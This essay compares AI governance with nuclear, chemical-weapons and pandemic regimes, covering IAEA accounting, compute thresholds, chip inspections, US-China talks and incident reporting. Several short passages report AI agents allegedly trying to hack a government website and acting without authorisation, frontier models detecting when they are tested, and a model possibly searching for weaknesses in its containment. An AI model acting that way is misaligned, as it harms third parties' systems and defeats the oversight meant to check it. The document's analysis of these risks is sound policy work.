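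The European Union's nuclear arrangements go further. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Commission sends its own inspectors to nuclear companies and can punish those companies directly. In 1990 it put the operator of a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration for breaking the rules on nuclear material. So states can give an international body power over a company. But the countries that did this were close allies already merging parts of their economies, and a similar arrangement would probably be much harder for the United States and China to accept.

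An AI treaty copied directly from the NPT would also miss the leading AI developers, which are based in the United States and China. Both countries are among the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they have no duty to accept full safeguards, and the IAEA inspects only what they volunteer. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it binds both countries on the same terms.

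### The Khan network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them to build the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and a circle of foreign businessmen sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Workshops in several countries made the parts. One of the manufacturers, a Malaysian engineering firm, said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship diverted to an Italian port, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

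Khan's supply network is the critics' best nuclear example. Safeguards concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared, while Khan's suppliers traded in machined metal parts. Pakistan had never joined the NPT. Malaysia had joined, but it had no general law controlling the export of such parts.

The scandal helped bring about Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in April 2004. It requires every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties, to ban private groups from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also control exports and protect sensitive materials. Because the Council can bind all states, one vote created duties that might have taken decades to spread by treaty.

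Compliance has been slower. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" controls and leaves governments considerable room to interpret that phrase. The committee that oversees it collects reports and arranges help, but it has no inspectors.

A similar resolution could require every state to outlaw the theft of frontier model weights, for example, including states with no interest in an AI treaty. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto it. Customs officers could also do little to enforce it, because a stolen model can cross a border as a file, whereas Khan's customers needed crates of equipment.

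### The Baruch Plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, which would have removed the problem of private ownership. A group of American officials and advisers wrote it, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as their main scientific voice. They thought inspection alone would fail, because rival states would hide things and inspectors would struggle to tell a power programme from a weapons programme. Under their plan, any dangerous plant in other hands would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended.

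Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his representative, took a modified version to the United Nations that June. He added punishment for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out controls. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and abandoned its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the new authority. The American navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes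 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan in 1948.

Hatz summarises a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who attribute the plan's loss of early support to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the American lead, so they warn against AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage.

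The warning is sensible, but one failed negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule. Stalin had ordered his own crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused even a fair plan that stopped it. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, acknowledge the early failures but still count the later regime as one of the most successful cases of governing a new technology. They also concede that AI governance cannot take a dozen years, as nuclear governance did.

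### Companies at the table, or no table

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), all affiliated with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accept most of what the critics say about companies. They write that AI is poorly suited to treaties that cover capabilities states can define, limit and monitor. They think AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. They also do not expect existing forums to help quickly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement. At that year's NPT review conference, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft final document, then failed to agree on a final document.

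Shaw and colleagues propose treating AI companies as participants in arms control. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities, think tanks and US national laboratories to Pacific Grove, California. The aim was to influence design and release decisions before a technology becomes too embedded to restrain. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which is that AI developers must contribute to governing risks in advance. Others cover human control over the use of nuclear weapons and the inclusion of countries that are usually left out. Shaw and colleagues want a standing forum for this work, with a second conference in April 2027, to support the existing treaties.

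The proposal includes the people who know the technology in the discussions, which helped with the chemical treaty. But the chemical companies were commenting on rules that would soon bind them and their competitors, whereas the California process has no binding rules. Shaw and colleagues also admit that many firms and investors do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the process, which is encouraging, but endorsing it doesn't commit them to delaying a product.

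Dodge and Hochberg do not want such a forum. In their July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over it as one for chips, factories, talent and electricity. They want the United States to deny these inputs to China and its allies and to move as fast as possible itself. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the two.

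Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty limiting missiles is a bad model for software, but arms control has always included other kinds of agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers a general-purpose industry and bans only certain purposes. Its inspectors can test for chemicals, however, and what AI inspectors could measure is still an open problem. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of keeping chips away from China has much the same problem, because Washington has to know where the chips are, and the paper gives several examples of it failing to find out. If Washington learned to track chips well enough to keep them from China, some of that tracking could also support an agreement.

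Their political objection is stronger. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and Chinese companies to ignore it with their government's approval. The Soviet Union did something similar when it ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention had no inspectors, so the episode is a good reason not to rely on promises alone, but a weaker argument against a treaty with inspections.

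Dodge and Hochberg also think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. Boudreaux and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from 1946, when the country that was behind refused arms control. Which of them is right probably depends on the treaty's terms. A ceiling that the leader has almost reached gives the follower time to catch up, while a freeze preserves the leader's advantage. Negotiators could spend years choosing between the two before they discuss inspections.

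### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are a long way from negotiating either kind of limit. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

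Both governments announced the system later that week, after President Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The American version, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

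On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still did not include who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

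Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent returned with one new agreement, which he described on television in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later describes a much narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The two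 presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

These are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting either side's capabilities. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures may suit AI better than arms control for now, but they still depend on private companies. The US government can warn China about a runaway model only if the company that lost control of it promptly tells the government, and the code of conduct that American companies accepted in September is voluntary. Sharing test methods is also delicate. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. With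 AI, much of that information belongs to companies that are also trying to keep it from one another.

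## Can inspectors count computing power as they count uranium?

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually start with chips, because training a frontier model takes so many. Whether inspectors could count chips the way the IAEA counts uranium depends on how nuclear accounting works, which is more like bookkeeping than detective work.

### How the IAEA balances the books

A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and hands over the design of every plant that holds any. Inspectors check that each plant matches its design, so they know where material can enter and leave. The operator keeps a ledger of everything that crosses the boundary of each accounting area and, usually once a year, measures the material present. Inspectors check the result by counting items, weighing containers, taking radiation readings and sending samples to a laboratory.

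Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container of plutonium shows the next inspector whether anyone has opened the container, though it won't stop a thief. If the seal is intact, nobody has to measure the contents again. Cameras cover places such as reactors' used-fuel ponds, where a heavy transport cask should appear only if the operator has declared a shipment.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sum on which all this rests. The result is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

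MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 500 kg, takes in 300 kg and ships out 250 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If the operator measures only 546 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for, but that doesn't necessarily mean theft. Plutonium in liquid form sticks to pipes, and no measurement of it is exact. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of about 1% for this kind of plant, or 5.5 kg in this example, so a 4 kg shortfall is within the expected error. At a site that handles whole items such as fuel assemblies, nothing should be unaccounted for, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy.

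The agency judges how much a loss matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (below 20%). The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their visits around these times so that they can detect a loss before the material could be made into a bomb.

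The system is less exact than it looks. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an annual balance is far from enough for the largest plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth of their current size. The quantities have been stable, though. A passage quoted by Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, shows that the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, already used 25 kg and 75 kg for the two grades of uranium.

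### Chips and training runs

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because each chip is a separate item with a serial number and none is lost as residue in pipes. An inspectorate could start from the manufacturers' sales records, add and subtract transfers, and expect to account for every chip. In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry and co-authors argued that compute is a better target for governments than data or algorithms, because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and because so few companies make the best chips. They also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

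Uranium becomes part of the bomb, whereas a chip can be used for one training run after another. Belfield's comparison of chips with centrifuges fits better, because both are equipment for making the dangerous product, which for chips is the model's weights. To learn what a country has made, an inspector must therefore find out what its chips have been used for, as well as where they are.

The FLOP in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 32,000 H100s would need about three months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

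Some laws already use such totals. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then give regulators risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses 10^26, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. Exceeding these thresholds brings extra duties but not a ban, and developers calculate their own totals.

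Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further and use a compute threshold to trigger a pause in training. They admit that compute is only an indirect sign of danger. They prefer it, with good reason, to tests of what a model can do, because testers cannot look for a failure nobody has imagined and a compute limit can take effect before the model exists.

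However, inspectors would have to work fast. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. At 40% of full speed, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days and 10^25 in under five hours. An annual stocktake would show that the chips were still in the building, but not how their owner had used them. To find that out, inspectors would need continuous readings or logs that the owner could not alter.

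### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A capability first reached at 10^27 FLOP will need 10^27/g^t after t years, so it drops below a threshold of 10^26 when g^t equals 10. That happens after

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. If g is 3, the threshold stops catching that capability after about 2.1 years. If g is 10, it takes one year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the same point in terms of hardware. At a threefold yearly gain, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

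Nobody knows g well. Anson Ho surveyed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The error bars on the published estimates he collected run from 1.1 to 300. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores are near the top, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of data points. If a model matched one released a month earlier using a fifth of the compute, the implied annual gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million, which is the sort of result *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against.

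| Estimate of g | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Epoch AI, low end of range | 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, high end of range | 50-fold | 7 months |
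| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The lowest and highest figures measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed to isolate the effect of better algorithms. An inspector has no reason to do that, because a developer trying to stay under a limit would also use better data, which Ho thinks accounts for a good part of the progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level, which is closer to what an inspector wants to know. However, its estimate depends on weights that the analyst chose by judgement, and MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. A regulator could reasonably plan for a threshold to stop catching a given capability in one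 to two years, though this could well happen sooner.

In September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. This figure differs from g because it measures the cost of running a finished model on test questions, which also depends on factors such as chip prices. It helps show who can afford to use a capable model, but not how much compute someone would need to train one.

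One line of research is more encouraging for inspectors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Ho gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times as large. Two such changes may explain most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If that holds for newer methods, people confined to small clusters gain less than the averages suggest, and a cap on compute would slow the fall in compute requirements. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions extend to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth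 in training compute.

Comparing individual models shows how loosely training compute now tracks capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the original March 2023 version scores 126 on Epoch's index of overall capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147, though its training run may have been 86 times as large as Kimi's. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. The EU's compute threshold alone would therefore cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. EU officials can also designate a model on grounds other than compute.

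Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, even where officials can do so without a new law, as in the EU. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies. If a government raises the threshold to limit that number, more capabilities that were once at the frontier fall below it. To keep covering a particular dangerous capability, the government has to lower the threshold instead. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, the threshold must drop from 10^26 to 10^24 in about four years, and by then it will cover a great many ordinary developers.

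The strictest proposals therefore try to hold g itself down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving current, safe applications available. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on this treaty. States would ban training above a threshold, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty proposal, thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. The IAEA has never had to do this to keep its significant quantities valid, because no research programme cuts the plutonium needed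 for a bomb tenfold every year or two. Limits on research are also much harder to win support for and to verify than a count of chips.

### Capabilities that spread without a large training run

Neither a training threshold nor a chip cartel stops people from getting a finished model. Barnett notes that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

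The IAEA's equation cannot detect the copying of model weights. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the closing stock is 8 kg short, but the owner of copied weights still has the originals, so the material unaccounted for is zero. Disarmament is hard to prove for the same reason, since a state could delete a dangerous model in front of foreign inspectors but could not show them that it had kept no copy.

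Developers also give weights away. A May analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months. When developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, attackers can study the fix to find the hole it closes. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on their cyber index, do this with Firefox, and it produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

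A follower can also learn from a leader's model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A regulator could add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total, but would first have to find out that the smaller model was trained on its outputs. If the developer had bought those outputs through an ordinary customer account, an inspector at its data centre might see only a modest training run on text.

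Training totals also leave out the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models that give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a model trained below a threshold may still do dangerous things for a user who can pay for enough running time. Barnett thinks this problem might be containable, since a very large amount of running time would require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

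Distributed training is harder to contain. A developer who split a run between 32 sites, each with 1,000 H100s, could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in the same three months as one large site. Connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Inspectors could respond by lowering the size at which they monitor a cluster, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Counting chips was attractive because inspectors would only need to visit a few giant data centres, and each of these measures is more intrusive than that.

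Any accounting system would also start with some chips already unaccounted for. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips. If they performed like H100s and were all in one place, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with undeclared sites in Iraq, but undeclared uranium still has to be enriched, while smuggled chips are ready to use.

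### What would have to exist first

Mauricio Baker, who studied the record of nuclear verification while at Stanford, is cautiously optimistic about chip inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest system used for each of three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. Weaker, earlier systems did miss serious violations. Some failures of the strong systems may have gone undetected, and Baker counts only a few serious attempts to cheat them, so their good record rests on few cases.

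Baker confines his argument to training that relies on thousands of specialised chips. He imagines that mechanisms built into the chips would let an inspector check whether a training run had followed agreed rules. Yonadav Shavit, whose work he draws on, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could later test whether the recorded training produced the saved snapshots, in theory without taking the company's secrets away with them.

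States would object to such inspections, and Baker compares each likely objection with something that states have already accepted. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are, and the superpowers even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but he roughly estimates that the direct cost would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres. He concludes that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

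That conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Baker points out that the strong nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake.

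The history is persuasive on the second preparation, but the first remains unfinished. In the summer of 2026, critics of a joint American-Chinese slowdown were still arguing that a determined government could fake a chip's workload by extracting its cryptographic keys, or even by using a laser to flip bits inside it. Baker's case concerns whether inspectors can check a rule based on compute, and it leaves open how long such a rule would stay useful. He does say in a footnote that a threshold should ideally move as training becomes more efficient.

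### Auditors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety think that governments don't need to wait for tamper-proof chips. They want the United States and China to place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around freely, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use.

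This would let governments regulate what a FLOP total does not measure. For instance, inspectors could see whether a company was letting AI systems run research on their own, or which skills it was training into a model after initial training. Companies already record most of this for their own purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which outside auditors would have secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It also finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

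Choussat and Khoja give a weak answer to the obvious objection that a company would be showing its most valuable secrets to a rival power. They reply that states can steal those secrets anyway. That may be true, but a government that believed this would probably spend more on security before letting a rival's inspectors in. They also compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. But a competent engineer would learn a great deal from a year of reading a laboratory's code, while inspectors who counted warheads at an agreed base learned very little about how to build one.

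The plan still includes counting chips. An inspector inside a known company cannot see a secret project somewhere else, so Choussat and Khoja would also compare chip makers' production and sales records with the compute at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use. The chip count would only have to show that no large project is missing from the list. It could do this fairly well, because 32,000 missing chips are easier to notice than an unusual use of known chips.

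### Which goals a count would serve

Much of the disagreement about compute accounting arises because people want it for different purposes. It suits a temporary agreement between a few states not to train models larger than today's biggest. Training at that scale involves large sites and tens of thousands of chips, and a year or two of falling compute requirements would weaken the limit without making it meaningless.

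Counting computing power would also suit a system meant only to give warning. Governments would require companies to register large clusters, report large training runs and share what they learned about the resulting models, but would not cap the computing power they used. Missing a few runs would be tolerable, and a country would have less reason to cheat, since it would not have to give up a model it reported honestly. This system could also serve as the incomplete first system that Baker recommends.

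The usefulness of a warning depends on how much time it leaves to respond. The IAEA sets its deadlines by how long a country needs to turn stolen material into a bomb. The nearest AI equivalent is the time before a frontier capability appears in a model that anyone can download, which is now about half a year for cyber capabilities. Software companies could fix many security holes in that time if officials passed the warning on promptly. Half a year is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen, so a warning about biological weapons would be less useful unless preparations had begun earlier. If thieves copied a model's weights on the day training finished, there would be hardly any time to respond.

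Counting compute is a poor way to keep a particular capability permanently out of reach, which is the goal people usually have in mind when they compare chips to uranium. Horowitz and Kahn, who criticize the non-proliferation model, write in AI Frontiers that export controls give the controlling country a window before others catch up, and that the policy question is then how to use that time. Compute thresholds, too, only delay others. Inspectors also cannot tell from a count of chips whether a model is safe, who is using it or whether someone has stolen it. A government worried mainly about theft would do better to start with security where companies store their model weights.

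## Do rules made for pathogens fit AI systems?

Unlike nuclear inspectors, health authorities have no scarce material to count. A virus copies itself, and people who feel well can spread it, so health authorities rely on early warning, containment and shared remedies. AI models are also easy to copy, so in this respect the pandemic approach fits AI better than the nuclear one. AI versions of the main elements of the pandemic approach already exist, though companies run most of them voluntarily.

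### Reporting outbreaks and reporting AI incidents

A duty to report works only if people know what to report. Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, in the amended text from the Council of the European Union, governments use a flow chart to decide whether they must tell the WHO about an event within 24 hours. States adopted the flow chart when they rewrote the regulations after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Governments must report even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu. They must report other events if they judge that at least two of four conditions hold: the effect on health is serious, the event is unusual, it could well cross borders, or it could well lead to limits on travel or trade. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia can therefore require a report before anyone has identified the cause.

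AI developers have no such chart. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, an OpenAI research lead, as saying there was "no industry wide framework" with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wrote its own procedure in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The company publishes within six business days if the case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. The oldest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later.

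Under the health rules, a risk that a problem will spread to others is a reason to report it within a day. At OpenAI, an incident that has reached another organisation's systems will usually go on the slowest track. There is a decent reason for this, since that organisation may need time to close a security hole before attackers read about it. But the health rules protect sensitive information without delaying the first report. A government notifies the WHO, which can keep the report confidential while it investigates. An AI rule could likewise require a private report on the first day and a public one later.

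California's 2025 law requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already hurt people or that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to show how its practices meet this law and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Like the health rules, this definition covers harm that has not yet happened. But health officials can draw on a century of outbreaks when they judge whether six cases might become six thousand, while AI developers have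 only a few years of incidents.

The fear of closed borders that leads governments to conceal outbreaks is well founded. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had moved to restrict travel from the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for its good science. The WHO's main remedy is that it can take reports from doctors, journalists or foreign laboratories and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. A government has less to gain from silence if it expects these sources to reveal the outbreak anyway. With animal diseases, many governments also pay farmers for culled livestock, partly so that farmers will call a vet when their animals fall sick.

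AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and nobody compensates them for disclosing incidents. But outsiders can sometimes detect incidents themselves. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) describes a claim by Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the claim. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. An AI agent that interferes with other people's systems therefore leaves traces, although a copied file of weights may not.

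Transluce had no international office that could take its report and demand an answer from the company by the next day. Such an office is probably the easiest part of the health system to copy, because it needs no new science and little power. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that the amendments in force since September 2025 gave the WHO no new powers. The office would still need an agreed list of reportable events, and companies would have to answer to it through their governments, as chemical companies do.

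### Natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks

One objection is that a frontier model, unlike a natural virus, has a company that owns it, paying customers and goals of a sort.

A virus has no owners or customers, but disease control has often had to deal with industries that wanted to keep operating. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because a mutated coronavirus was spreading among them. The government then had to admit that it lacked the legal authority to cull healthy herds.

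The point about intentions is stronger. A virus can evolve past a defence, but it doesn't plan, and it behaves the same way whether or not a scientist is watching. Research that Rost cites found that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them.

Laboratory leaks are a closer comparison for AI than natural outbreaks are. Somebody chose to keep or create the hazard, somebody paid for the work, and a known institution stands to lose its reputation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English cattle from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that a government institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine maker. Investigators thought leaking drains were the most likely route but could not establish which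 occupant the virus had come from. Merial's position was similar to an AI developer's, because it was growing a dangerous virus in bulk to make a useful product for paying customers.

AI models are easier to contain than pathogens in some ways and harder in others. An escaped virus spreads unaided, whereas a model needs computers to run on, and a company can switch off a model that has never left its own machines. But a model might search for weaknesses in its containment, while the virus at Pirbright escaped through a hole in the drain without looking for one. Engineers can also test a sealed laboratory and reasonably expect it to hold the next germ. An isolated computing environment that held one model may fail against a more capable one, so developers have to test the containment again for every model.

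### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

A biosafety officer can normally choose the containment level before the work begins, because scientists already know the germ. If they don't, officers conventionally assume it is as dangerous as it could reasonably be. In early 2020, the WHO advised laboratories growing the new coronavirus to use level 3, before anyone had a reliable estimate of how deadly it was.

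Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes its AI Safety Levels, tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For example, a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon would need level 3 safeguards, which meant stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and measures to stop users from getting help with such weapons.

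A virologist can usually learn how dangerous a known pathogen is before handling it, but AI developers find out much of what a model can do after they have trained it. OpenAI, which grades its models under its own policy, first announced that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By the time OpenAI settled on the grade, it had been handling the model for weeks at least.

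Biosafety's rule for unknown germs is a partial answer, and Anthropic has used it. In May 2025 the company applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A stricter version would require developers to train every new frontier model under the highest containment they have, then relax it if the tests go well. This would slow research and cost money, but nobody would have to predict a model's capabilities.

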